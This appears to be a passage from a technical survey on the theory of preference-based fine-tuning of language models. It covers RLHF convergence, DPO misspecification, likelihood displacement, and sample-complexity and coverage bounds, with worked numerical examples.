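π_{t+1} ∝ π_0^α · π_t^(1−α) · exp(r/β)

If developers repeat this update with a fixed reward, the error in the log probabilities is multiplied by 1−α each time, and the policy converges to one proportional to π_0 · exp(r/(αβ)). This is the usual optimum with a KL weight of αβ instead of β. At α = 0.5, the KL weight is halved, which doubles the optimisation pressure. Some of the improvement could come from this weaker KL penalty, but He and colleagues also report higher reward at the same KL divergence, which a weaker penalty alone would not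 explain.

### Assumptions that fail for large networks

The global convergence proofs assume a simple policy, such as a table of separate logits or a log-linear policy, whose logits are weighted sums of fixed features. Large networks don't meet this assumption, because they learn their features during training and use the same weights for all prompts. No comparable theorem shows that PPO on such a network reaches π_β. The vanishing-gradient bound covers general networks, but it limits the speed of training and does not guarantee that training reaches π_β.

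Most of the proofs also use exact gradients, which would require scoring every possible answer. Shah and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt in their main experiments, so a behaviour that occurs in 1 per cent of answers would appear in only about one group in twenty. Theoretical remedies for flat regions also have practical limits. Razin, Wang and colleagues explain that the natural gradient requires inverting a matrix with as many rows and columns as the model has parameters, and that entropy bonuses often help little with text because there are so many possible answers.

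Shared weights also allow rewarding an answer to one prompt to affect other prompts, which cannot happen with a tabular policy. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) splits this effect into a part due to the similarity of the contexts' internal features and a part due to changes in the features themselves. Features from different samples were strongly aligned, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. When the similarity is positive, the similarity part of a rewarded update raises the sampled token more than any other token, whatever the context. A phrase rewarded on one prompt can therefore become more likely on unrelated prompts.

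Tomihari proposes this as a reason models become more confident and less varied after reinforcement learning. The effect requires differences in reward between answers, or noise from small samples. Positive rewards alone cannot produce it on average, because giving every answer the same reward makes the expected update zero.

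## Proofs and counterexamples for training directly on preference pairs

DPO uses neither a reward model nor sampling during training, so it avoids the flat regions that slow policy gradients. For a tabular policy, it converges quickly to the same optimum as RLHF. But language models share weights between answers, and DPO can then converge to a policy worse than its starting point. It can also make the answers people chose less likely.

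### When DPO and RLHF share an optimum

Suppose people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model with a true reward r*, and the dataset is so large that the recorded win rates equal the true ones. The policy π being trained has an implicit reward, r̂(y) = β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), which implies a win rate for every pair. The DPO loss is a sum over pairs, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data, and each term is smallest when the implied win rate equals the true one. A policy that matches all the win rates therefore minimises the loss whatever the weights, and the RLHF optimum π_β for r* does this.

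π_β is the only minimizer of the loss if the comparisons link all the answers, directly or through other answers, and the reference policy gives each answer some probability. If no comparison includes an answer, the loss doesn't determine that answer's probability. The policy class must also contain π_β, which is guaranteed for a table with a separate logit for each answer but not for a real network.

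Real datasets often have only one label per pair, so every recorded preference looks unanimous. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* that DPO then keeps widening the margin. The exact minimum of the DPO loss can lie far from the RLHF optimum in this case.

### How fast tabular DPO converges

The speed depends on how developers choose the pairs. Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, analyse a tabular softmax policy with exact gradients and rewards between 0 and 1. They measure the error on a pair as the true difference in reward minus the implicit one:

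δ(y, y′) = [r*(y) − r*(y′)] − [r̂(y) − r̂(y′)]

Training starts at the reference policy, where r̂ is zero and the error is at most 1. With K possible answers and a step size of 1/(β²K), they prove these bounds:

| Choice of pairs | Largest error after T steps | After 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.588^T | 0.07 |
| Mixed, guided by the current policy | 0.611^(2^T − 1) | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Mixed, guided by the true reward | 0.5^(2^T − 1) | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

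Uniform sampling converges linearly, meaning that each step cuts the error by a constant factor, while mixed sampling converges quadratically, with each step roughly squaring the error. An example with rewards of 0, 1/3 and 1 proves that uniform sampling cannot do better than a linear rate, even with step sizes up to twice as large.

The gap arises because the slope of the logistic function varies between pairs. DPO's gradient depends on the difference between true and implied win rates, which near the optimum is about δ times this slope. The slope is 0.25 for evenly matched answers and 0.20 for answers whose rewards differ by 1, so uniform sampling corrects pairs with unequal rewards more slowly. The inverse of the slope is 2 + e^(r−r′) + e^(r′−r). A mixed sampler draws some pairs uniformly, which accounts for the 2. For the other pairs, it draws one answer in proportion to e^r and the other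 in proportion to e^(−r), which accounts for the remaining terms. Every pair then improves at the same rate, and the right step size cancels all of the error except a remainder proportional to its square. Since the true reward is unknown, the practical version uses r̂ instead.

None of these bounds depends on how likely the reference policy makes an answer. In tabular DPO, the size of the update to an answer depends on how often it appears in the comparisons, whereas the policy gradient also scales the update by the answer's current probability. Much of this advantage disappears in practice because developers usually draw the pairs from a language model, so answers that are unlikely under that model rarely appear in the comparisons. Sampling uniformly from all possible texts would avoid this but yield mostly gibberish.

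For noisy gradients, Shi and colleagues prove that the mixed samplers reduce the typical error to at most 14 times the noise scale, provided the noise is small and the policy-guided version rejects some extreme pairs. They leave open the case of uniform sampling with noisy gradients. In tests on language models, they approximated the policy-guided sampler by mixing the logits of the current and reference policies. After three rounds on the Safe-RLHF dataset, their model beat the starting model on 80.7 per cent of test prompts, compared with 73.3 per cent for standard DPO and 78.3 per cent for DPO with both answers drawn from the current policy. On a second dataset, their model's lead over DPO with both answers drawn from the current policy was 0.9 points, within the variation between runs. The reward model that labelled the training pairs also scored these comparisons, so the gains may not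 carry over to human judges.

### DPO and RLHF with log-linear policies

A log-linear policy is closer to a real network because its answers share weights. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compares RLHF and DPO for such policies, with linear rewards and n recorded comparisons. When the features can express both the true reward and the regularised optimum, the DPO loss satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, and DPO's optimisation error after t steps of gradient descent is at most of order (1/β)(1 − β/n)^t. For RLHF, fitting the reward contributes an error of order (1 − 1/n)^t, and a version of the natural policy gradient adds e^(−t)/β.

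With 10,000 comparisons and β = 0.1, the DPO bound shrinks by a factor of e in about 100,000 steps, while the bound for fitting the reward takes about 10,000. Both are upper limits, so the comparison doesn't prove that DPO is slower.

RLHF and DPO also differ in how much data they need. The bounds on how far each method falls short of the best true reward both include a term for the KL penalty. The remaining term is of order √(d_R/n) for RLHF and d_P/(βn) for DPO, where n is the number of comparisons and d_R and d_P are the numbers of features in the reward and the policy. Setting β to √(d_P/n) turns DPO's term into √(d_P/n), so RLHF has the advantage when the reward has fewer features than the policy. With 100 reward features, 10,000 policy features and a million comparisons, the term is about 0.01 for RLHF and 0.1 for DPO, ignoring constants.

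If the true reward is not linear in the features, RLHF has an extra error term that more data cannot remove. DPO's extra term is proportional to β, and Nika and colleagues argue that developers can control it by tuning β. This would make DPO safer when the models are too simple. RLHF can be safer if only the policy is too simple and RLHF learns the reward accurately.

### Converging to the wrong policy

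Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, construct a small example of this. One prompt has three answers with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the answers logits of θ, −θ and 0, so it can raise answer 1's logit only by lowering answer 2's. The reference policy has θ = 0, so it gives each answer a probability of 1/3 and earns an average reward of 1.

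The dataset contains 5 comparisons of answers 1 and 2, 5 of answers 2 and 3, and 50 of answers 1 and 3. The win rates are exactly those of the Bradley–Terry model. At β = 1 the implicit rewards equal the logits, and setting the derivative of the DPO loss to zero gives

10 · [σ(−1) − σ(2θ)] − 5 · [σ(2) − σ(−θ)] + 50 · [σ(1) − σ(θ)] = 0

The terms belong to pairs 1–2, 2–3 and 1–3, in that order. The first two pull θ below zero, towards the best answer. The third term has most of the weight and pulls θ towards 1, because answer 1 beats answer 3 in 73 per cent of comparisons. The solution is θ = 0.40.

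| Policy | θ | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| DPO, counts 5, 5, 50 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.895 |
| DPO, counts 10, 10, 10 | −0.43 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.17 |

With the unbalanced counts, DPO makes the best answer the least likely one and lowers the average reward, even though the data contain no mistakes, the optimisation is exact and the reference policy covers every answer equally. This happens because no value of θ matches all three win rates, so the pair counts determine which ones DPO fits poorly. If the other two counts stay at 5, θ takes the wrong sign once pair 1–3 has more than 18 comparisons. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, in general, DPO projects the true reward onto the set of rewards that the policy class can express, with the pair counts as weights.

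Lowering β doesn't help here. The loss depends only on the product βθ, so at β = 0.1 the solution is θ = 4.0, which gives answer 1 a probability of 98 per cent and the best answer 0.03 per cent. IPO also fails on the unbalanced data, but less severely, with an average reward of 0.969. RLHF with the correct reward cannot fall below the reference policy's average, because keeping the reference policy is always an option. At β = 1, its exact optimum within this one-parameter family is close to θ = −1, with an average reward of about 1.42.

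### How a preferred answer can lose probability

The DPO loss rewards a wider margin between two answers, and the margin can widen while both become less likely. The gradient makes this precise. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of log π for the winning and losing answers. A DPO step moves the weights in the direction g_w − g_l. For a small step, the log probabilities change by

Δ log π(y_w) = c · (‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l)

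Δ log π(y_l) = c · (g_w · g_l − ‖g_l‖²)

where c is positive and depends on the step size, β and how well the policy already ranks the pair. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, state an equivalent theorem for the probabilities themselves. Subtracting the second line from the first shows that the margin grows by c · ‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative. The winning answer nevertheless loses probability whenever g_w · g_l exceeds ‖g_w‖². This happens when the two gradients point in similar directions and the losing answer's gradient is longer. If the lengths are 1 and 2 and the cosine between them is 0.9, the winner's log probability falls by 0.8c and the loser's by 2.2c.

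For a tabular policy and a single pair, the winner's log probability changes by c · (1 − π(y_w) + π(y_l)), which is always positive. The winner's probability can therefore fall only if the policy has shared weights or the data contain other pairs.

The probability of a preferred answer can fall even when training succeeds. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, most people prefer B to A, but B loses probability at the correct optimum when β is small because C is better still. The fall is harmful when the lost probability goes to worse answers.

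### Likelihood displacement between similar answers

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this drop likelihood displacement and define it as a decrease in the average log probability of the preferred answers while the loss improves. They first produced it with a single prompt and one-token answers. Training OLMo-1B, a small open language model, to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and raised the probability of "Yes". Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but raised the probability of variants with the same meaning, such as "yes".

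The theory explains both outcomes through the vectors the model uses to score tokens. The model computes a hidden vector from the prompt, and a token's logit is the inner product of this hidden vector with the token's vector W. Training on one pair moves the hidden vector in the direction W₊ − W₋, where W₊ is the preferred token's vector and W₋ is the rejected token's. The logit of every other token z then rises or falls according to the inner product of W_z with that difference.

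Suppose that the first coordinate of these vectors encodes negation and the second something unrelated. Let "No" be (1, 0), "Never" (2, 1) and "Yes" (−1, 0). A step along the difference between "No" and "Never", (−1, −1), raises the logit of "Yes" by 1 and lowers those of "No" by 1 and "Never" by 3. The margin of "No" over "Never" grows as intended, but because "Never" encodes negation more strongly than "No", the step also moves away from negation. If "Never" were (0.5, 1) instead, the same preference would raise "No" and lower "Yes".

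For longer answers, the hidden vectors at each position matter too. Razin, Malladi and colleagues treat these vectors as free parameters and prove that the preferred answer falls faster the more its hidden vectors align with those of the rejected answer, so long as certain coefficients are positive, as they mostly were in practice. They turn this into the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

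CHES = H₊ · H₋ − ‖H₊‖²

Here H₊ and H₋ are the sums of the hidden vectors over the preferred and rejected answers. The score has the same form as the gradient condition above. Models trained on 512-pair subsets of UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, showed larger falls in the probability of preferred answers when the subset's score was higher, in exactly the order predicted. In the subsets with the lowest scores, that probability rose. The number of edits separating the two answers did not predict the falls.

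Their refusal experiment shows how harmful displacement can be. They sampled two answers to each unsafe prompt from two models with some safety training, then trained the models with DPO to prefer refusals to compliance. For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both answers were refusals, and a separate reward model picked the preferred one. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on test prompts. The training aimed only to make the models refuse, so a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the result.

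### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland described a related mechanism in 2024, which they called the squeezing effect. It comes from the half of the DPO update that lowers the probability of the rejected answer. Where both answers continue from the same text, the two halves of the update partly cancel. Once the answers diverge, the later tokens of the rejected answer occur in contexts that the preferred answer never reaches, so the update's direct effect there is only to lower their probability.

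Suppose such a context has three possible next tokens, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and training pushes down the third. With fixed features, the logits change in proportion to 0.7, 0.2 and −0.9, because the logit of each token other than the rejected one rises in proportion to that token's probability. One step of unit size gives probabilities of 0.83, 0.14 and 0.02. The second token loses probability although it was not rejected, and the most likely token gains all the probability that the other two lose. By Ren and Sutherland's lemma, the most likely token other than the rejected one always gains probability.

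Jian and colleagues observed a similar shift in whole answers. They asked a small Qwen model for 11 × 12 and trained it on five correct and five incorrect answers, leaving out the model's single most likely answer. DPO made the correct answers more probable and the incorrect ones less probable, as intended, but it also made the omitted answer more probable.

The curvature of the loss determines how fast this happens. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, follow the residual, the vector of predicted probabilities minus the target label. For a step size s, one gradient step multiplies each component of the residual by approximately

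1 − s · μ · λ

where λ is the curvature of the loss in that component's direction and μ is the squared length of the feature vector. For a preferred token s is positive, so the residual shrinks. Pushing a token down is equivalent to a negative s, so the residual grows, and it grows fastest where the curvature is highest. This analysis holds the features fixed and trains only the output layer, whereas the theory of displacement also lets the hidden vectors move. Each isolates part of what happens in a full network.

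### Proposed remedies

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO to address the misspecified optimum. It adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of each training answer and penalises offsets that would change the RLHF solution near the reference policy. In the three-answer example, the permitted offsets add equal amounts to answers 1 and 2, so the model can match all three win rates at θ = −0.50, with an average reward of 1.20. The guarantee covers only large β, and at β = 1 AuxDPO moves θ about half as far as the exact RLHF optimum does.

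With Llama-3.1-8B trained on UltraFeedback, AuxDPO reached 39.3 per cent on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro, against 27.1 per cent for DPO and 25.4 per cent for the untrained starting model. IPO did better than AuxDPO in one of the other comparisons. AuxDPO also led clearly when the experimenters trained only the last layer or a small adapter, which fits the explanation that a restricted policy class causes the problem. These benchmarks measure whether models pick correct or preferred answers, not whether people prefer the models' own writing.

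Razin, Malladi and colleagues countered displacement by filtering the data. When they kept only the 5 per cent of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, the refusal rate rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15 per cent also worked, but the rate fell again when they kept more. The high-scoring pairs mostly contained two refusals or two compliant answers, so the filter kept pairs that contrasted a refusal with a compliant answer. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred answers also prevented the drop, but it raised the refusal rate less than filtering did.

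Another filter uses preference variance, which Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, define as the variance of the implied win rate over pairs of answers that the policy generates. They state that the DPO gradient for a prompt satisfies

‖∇L‖ ≤ 8 · β · L_max · G · PVar^(1/3)

where L_max is the maximum answer length, G bounds how strongly the logits depend on the weights, and PVar is the preference variance. At the start of training, every implied win rate is one half, so the variance is zero and the bound would require a zero gradient. The actual gradient on a labelled pair is then (β/2)(g_l − g_w), which is generally not zero. The bound therefore cannot hold for externally labelled pairs at that point. A second version calculates the variance with a separate reward model and adds error terms, including the largest gap between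 that model's reward and r̂, which can be large early in training.

The selection rule has better support than the theorem. Guo and colleagues found that training on the 10 per cent of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest variance, as estimated by a reward model, worked better than training on the whole dataset. Like the CHES filter, the rule discards prompts whose answers hardly differ in quality.

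Sharpness-aware training evaluates the gradient at slightly perturbed weights, which penalises high curvature. Luo and colleagues prove that, for small steps and a perturbation of the right sign, this method slows the growth of the most likely token. Their version perturbs only the output layer and adds 2 to 3 per cent to training time. On Anthropic's dialogue dataset, Pythia-2.8B's win rate against the supervised model rose from 70.5 per cent with plain DPO to 72.3 per cent with the best of three perturbation sizes. The other two sizes lowered it to 69.5 and 68.5 per cent. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, Mistral-7B improved from 19.0 to 23.1 per cent.

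Luo and colleagues also repeated the refusal experiment with Gemma-2B-IT. Plain DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5 to 77.0 per cent, a much smaller drop than in the original experiment. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on the training settings. The rate was 81.4 per cent with sharpness-aware training, 84.6 per cent after filtering out half of the pairs by CHES score, and 93.2 per cent with both together.

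Jian and colleagues propose a bilevel method that continues supervised training during preference training. The inner problem fits good answers, and the outer problem minimises the DPO loss plus a penalty when the rejected answer's gradient has a larger norm than the preferred answer's. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 44.3 per cent after supervised training, 35.4 per cent after standard DPO and 49.3 per cent with the bilevel method. LLaMA-3.2-1B scored 50.5, 49.6 and 54.4 per cent respectively. Part of the gain may come from the additional supervised training on good answers rather than from a more stable preference loss.

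### Whether displacement has a predictable direction

For one-token answers and a known model, the token vectors determine which tokens gain probability at each moment in training. The two versions of "Never" show that the preference label alone is not enough to determine this. A formula also exists for longer answers, but Razin, Malladi and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to describe in general which kinds of answer gain probability. The direction of the shift depends on how a model happens to represent the answers, so two models trained on the same comparisons could shift in opposite directions.

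The squeezing effect is more predictable. It moves probability towards the answers that were already most likely, which tends to narrow the range of answers and strengthen the model's existing tendencies. If a model usually agrees with the user, lowering the probability of unlikely answers could make it agree more, whatever trait the annotators were judging.

DPO may also raise the probability of preferred answers more reliably when they are long than when they are short, even if annotators are indifferent to length. Hidden vectors in current models nearly always have positive inner products; for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99 per cent do. A longer rejected answer therefore tends to raise the CHES score. Razin, Malladi and colleagues noticed that the rejected answer was often the longer one in high-scoring pairs, but they did not measure whether the trained models wrote longer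 answers.

The refusal experiment suggests that developers could look for harmful shifts before training by counting how many pairs differ in a desirable trait and calculating CHES scores for the rest. When both answers in most pairs share the trait, the comparisons provide little direct training signal to preserve it. For example, pairs in which both answers correct a user's false belief could weaken correction, as pairs of refusals weakened refusal, but none of these experiments tested that case.

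## Guarantees from finite preference data and from data the model generates

The proofs for policy gradients and DPO mostly assume that the reward or the win rates are known. Developers must estimate them from a limited number of comparisons, so training can converge to the optimum of a mistaken reward. Statistical guarantees limit the damage from this estimation error, but only if the data include the kinds of answers that the trained policy will give. They also assume that the comparisons reflect the preferences the model should learn.

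### What a sample-complexity bound means

A sample-complexity bound is a number of comparisons, n, that is enough for a method to find, with high probability, a policy whose objective value is within ε of the maximum. A lower bound is a number of comparisons below which every method fails on at least one problem. Theorists mainly study how n grows as ε shrinks. If n grows like 1/ε², the error falls like n^(−1/2), and halving it takes four times as much data. If n grows like 1/ε, the error falls like 1/n, and halving it takes only twice as much.

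For methods that gather data during training, theorists often bound the regret, the total shortfall in objective value over T rounds. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per round goes to zero.

### Coverage

Suppose all answers to a prompt are equally good, and the reward model scores them correctly except for one, which it overrates by 1. The reference policy gives that answer once in a thousand samples, so the average squared error on its answers is only 0.001, and a dataset of 1,000 pairs has a 14 per cent chance of not containing the answer. At β = 0.1, however, the optimal policy gives that answer 96 per cent of the time, so the average squared error on its own answers is 0.96.

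A coverage coefficient limits this amplification. The usual one is the largest ratio π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) over all answers, which is about 960 in this example. Theorems differ in which policies π must have a small ratio:

| Type of coverage | Policies the data must cover |
|---|---|
| Global | Every possible policy |
| Local | Every policy within a given KL divergence of the reference policy |
| Single-policy | Only the optimum π_β |

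Global coverage with coefficient C requires the reference policy to give every possible answer a probability of at least 1/C. C must therefore be at least as large as the number of possible answers, which is enormous for text. Single-policy coverage is far easier to satisfy. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, the largest ratio is about 5 at β = 0.1, because the probability of answer C rises from 0.20 to almost 1. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) explains that offline guarantees need some condition of this kind because the learner cannot collect more data to fill gaps in coverage.

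### The n^(−1/2) bound from algorithmic stability

Li and colleagues bound how well a policy trained on n prompts performs on prompts in general. They treat the true reward as known, so n is the number of prompts, not comparisons. Their coverage condition applies to the features that determine this reward rather than to whole answers. It requires the features of any answer to any prompt to be a combination of directions in which the training data varies, plus a remainder that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n.

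Under these conditions, replacing one training prompt changes the policy's value on any prompt by at most order n^(−1/2). The shortfall from the best policy is of the same order, apart from logarithmic factors. The number of features does not affect the rate, but the constant is large if the features barely vary in some direction.

This bound applies to a policy at an exact stationary point. Gradient ascent for T steps adds an error of order T^(−1/4), and stochastic gradient ascent, which uses one prompt at a time, adds an error of order T^(−1/8). Matching the n^(−1/2) rate therefore takes n² steps of gradient ascent or n⁴ steps of stochastic gradient ascent, which with 10,000 prompts is 10^8 or 10^16 steps. Both guarantees apply to the policy at the step with the smallest gradient, not to the final policy, and developers could identify that step only by computing the full gradient at every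 step.

### How a KL penalty improves the rate

Earlier analyses of learning from comparisons bounded the loss in objective value by the average size of the error in the learned reward. Errors estimated from n samples are typically of order n^(−1/2), which gives a sample complexity of 1/ε². Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, prove a tighter inequality. If Δ is the error in the learned reward and π̂ is its exact optimum, then

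J(π_β) − J(π̂) ≤ η · E[Δ(x, y)²]

The expectation is over answers sampled from the optimal policy for a reward between the learned reward and the true one. Squared errors shrink like 1/n, where n is the number of samples, so the sample complexity falls to order 1/ε.

The improvement arises because the penalised objective is smooth and therefore nearly flat around its maximum. For two answers that are equally likely under the reference policy, with a true reward difference of 1 and β = 1, overestimating the difference by 0.1 lowers the objective value by about 0.001, and overestimating it by 0.2 lowers it by about 0.004. Without a penalty, the best policy puts all probability on one answer, so an error of 0.1 can make it pick an answer that is almost 0.1 worse.

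The faster rate applies only at high accuracy. Zhao and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, every method needs a number of samples of order

min(η/ε, 1/ε²)

multiplied by the logarithm of the number of distinguishable reward functions. The first term is smaller only when ε is below β. At β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001 it is 10,000, compared with 1,000,000 for the second.

Their method reaches this rate in two stages. It first collects comparisons of the reference policy's answers, fits a reward to them and computes the optimal policy for that reward. It then collects comparisons of this intermediate policy's answers and refits the reward to all the data. Once the first stage has brought the reward error below β everywhere, the intermediate policy covers the true optimum with a ratio of at most e⁴, about 55. The total number of comparisons is of order η²D² + η/ε, where D² compares the largest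 squared disagreement between two candidate rewards on any answer with their average squared disagreement on the data. Poor coverage therefore adds to the number of comparisons instead of multiplying it. At β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, a D² of 100 gives 20,000 comparisons before constants. Their alternative bound, which relies on local coverage, multiplies η/ε by a coverage coefficient, and a coefficient of 100 would give 1,000,000.

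The guarantee assumes that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, that the true reward is bounded by B and belongs to the class being fitted, and that developers can compute both the best-fitting reward and its optimum exactly. When the data are comparisons, the bound also contains a factor of e^B, which is about 150 for B = 5.

*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) nearly determines the best achievable error for a fixed dataset of noisy scores. With S prompts, A possible answers to each and single-policy coverage C, this error is of order ηSAC/n under a strong penalty and √(SAC/n) under a weak one, with the change at η of about √(n/(SAC)). The paper's method subtracts a margin from each estimated reward, larger for answers with fewer samples, so that the policy does not favour rarely sampled answers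 that scored well by luck. The factor A makes the bound useless for whole text answers unless the reward model can generalise between them. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) finds a similar change from fast to slow rates when the two policies in the KL penalty are exchanged. It leaves open what happens when the reward class does not contain the true reward.

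The bounds are larger when an answer is treated as a chain of H decisions. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) reduces the dependence on H from H⁷ in the best earlier bound to H⁴, which is still 10⁸ at H = 100.

The penalty can also slow the growth of regret. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves that regret can grow like log T when the learner uses optimistic reward estimates, which lead it to try uncertain answers. At that rate, going from 1,000 rounds to a million doubles the regret, whereas the usual √T growth would multiply it by about 32. In simulations with four options and a million rounds, *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) found √T growth without a penalty and slower growth with one. All these fast rates are for regret measured against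 π_β, not against the policy with the highest raw reward.

### Over-optimisation in DPO

Over-optimisation occurs when further training improves the loss but makes the answers worse. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) identifies data coverage as one cause. It compares DPO with RLHF when both learn from the same fixed comparisons. RLHF still samples new answers during training, but needs no new human labels.

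Suppose the reference policy gives each of two equally good answers half the time and never gives a third. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio of the policy's probabilities for the two recorded answers. A policy that gives the three answers with probabilities 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 therefore has the same loss as the reference policy, although its KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite. Song and colleagues prove that infinite divergence remains possible even when DPO's implicit reward has a small average squared error on the reference policy's answers. They prove a similar result for IPO, and show that global coverage is enough to prevent this failure for DPO.

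RLHF can succeed with local coverage because its penalty applies to the answers that the policy samples. If the learned reward lies between −R and R, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 2R/β. This limit is loose. It equals 20 for R = 1 and β = 0.1, and a policy within it can still make some answers exponentially more likely than the reference policy does. The theorem has to assume a reasonable local coverage coefficient because the KL limit alone does not guarantee one.

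Moving probability to answers outside the data can be desirable. If rewards are linear in known features, the rewards of some answers can be inferred from comparisons of others. Song and colleagues construct a case in which DPO gives probability to the best answer, which is absent from the data, without raising the probability of any recorded answer. A fall in the probability of preferred answers can therefore indicate successful generalisation, whereas the displacement in the refusal experiment was harmful.

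As a remedy, Song and colleagues propose HyPO, which adds a KL penalty to DPO and estimates it from the current policy's unlabelled answers. On a summarisation task with Pythia-2.8B, this raised the win rate from 44.4 to 50.5 per cent and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49. HyPO still won less often than PPO, so they suggest that coverage may not explain the whole advantage of online training.

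### Why fresh answers improve coverage

New labels on the current policy's answers have a further benefit. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of DPO that repeatedly samples a batch of pairs from the current policy, obtains labels and fits a new policy. The loss uses the original reference policy in every round.

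The first batch brings the policy's weights closer to the optimum's. The new policy then gives the optimum's answers more often, so the next batch contains more information about them. In the worst case, the coverage coefficient at distance r from the optimum is e^(2r), which is about 22,000 at distance 5 and 7.4 at distance 1. With large enough batches, the distance shrinks by a constant factor per round until it reaches a floor that the batch size determines.

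For an error of ε in the weights, a learner restricted to the starting policy's answers needs at least order C/ε² comparisons in the worst case, where C is the initial coverage coefficient. On-policy DPO needs about the larger of

R²/ε² and C · ln(R/ε)

where R is the largest possible distance from the starting weights to the optimum. With C = 10,000, R = 10 and ε = 0.1, these expressions give 1,000,000 comparisons for the offline learner and 46,000 for the on-policy one. Both learners need around C comparisons to get started, but only the offline learner has to multiply C by 1/ε². The constants are large. A factor of 52e⁴, about 2,800, enters the on-policy bound when β = 1/R.

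The proof uses log-linear policies that can represent the optimum and a β of about 1/R, which keeps the true rewards bounded. It also requires the optimum's answers to vary in every feature direction. A variant that draws half of each batch from a designed set of prompts and answers needs only two rounds and removes the dependence on C. Building that set requires calculations over every prompt and possible answer, which is impractical for text.

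Kim and colleagues tested the principle on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using a reward model to provide the labels. The length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 32.0 per cent before training, 41.3 per cent after three passes of offline DPO and 45.4 per cent after three on-policy rounds. In a summarisation experiment, offline DPO stopped improving after its first pass and then declined, while on-policy DPO kept improving.

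### SAIL and bilevel training

When the policy supplies its own training data, the reward and the policy depend on each other. The policy maximises the learned reward, and the learned reward is a fit to comparisons of that policy's answers. Mathematicians call such a nested problem bilevel. SAIL, short for Self-Improving Alignment, uses the DPO formula to eliminate the reward and turn the problem into a single objective:

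J_SAIL(θ) = E[log σ(β · log(π_θ(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β · log(π_θ(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)))]

SAIL's objective looks like the DPO loss with the sign reversed, but its pairs come from π_θ, so changing the weights also changes which pairs appear. For a log-linear policy, the DPO loss on fixed pairs is convex, but the changing pairs in SAIL can make its objective non-concave.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, calculate where the objective is certain to remain strongly concave, and so to satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. For weights within a radius B of their starting values, it is enough that

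log(2 + e^(2x) + e^(−2x)) > e^(2x), where x = βB

At x = 0 the left side is 1.39 and the right side is 1. The two sides are equal at x ≈ 0.174, and the proof gives no guarantee for larger x.

This region covers only a small range of behaviour. The features have length at most 1, so the implicit rewards of two answers can differ by at most 2βB, or 0.35. Inside the region, the policy cannot represent any preference stronger than 59 per cent. Lowering β widens the permitted radius but leaves this limit unchanged.

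Wu and colleagues extend the guarantee by subtracting γ · KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) from the objective. They call this penalty reverse KL, but Song and colleagues use that name for the usual RLHF penalty, KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref). For log-linear policies, the subtracted term is concave in the weights, so a large enough γ makes the objective strongly concave throughout a bounded set of weights. The theorem's formula for the minimum γ probably contains a sign error. Its two negative logarithms make the minimum eventually fall as the set grows, but the argument implies that it should rise.

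With the penalty, the objective gap shrinks geometrically and the sample complexity is of order (1/ε) · log(1/ε). The theorem has four assumptions:

- The policy is log-linear with fixed features, and training projects its weights back into the bounded set after every step.
- Every direction of change in the weights alters the answer probabilities by at least a minimum amount.
- The objective is smooth, with a small constant L limiting how fast its gradient changes.
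- The gradient estimates are correct on average and have bounded variance.

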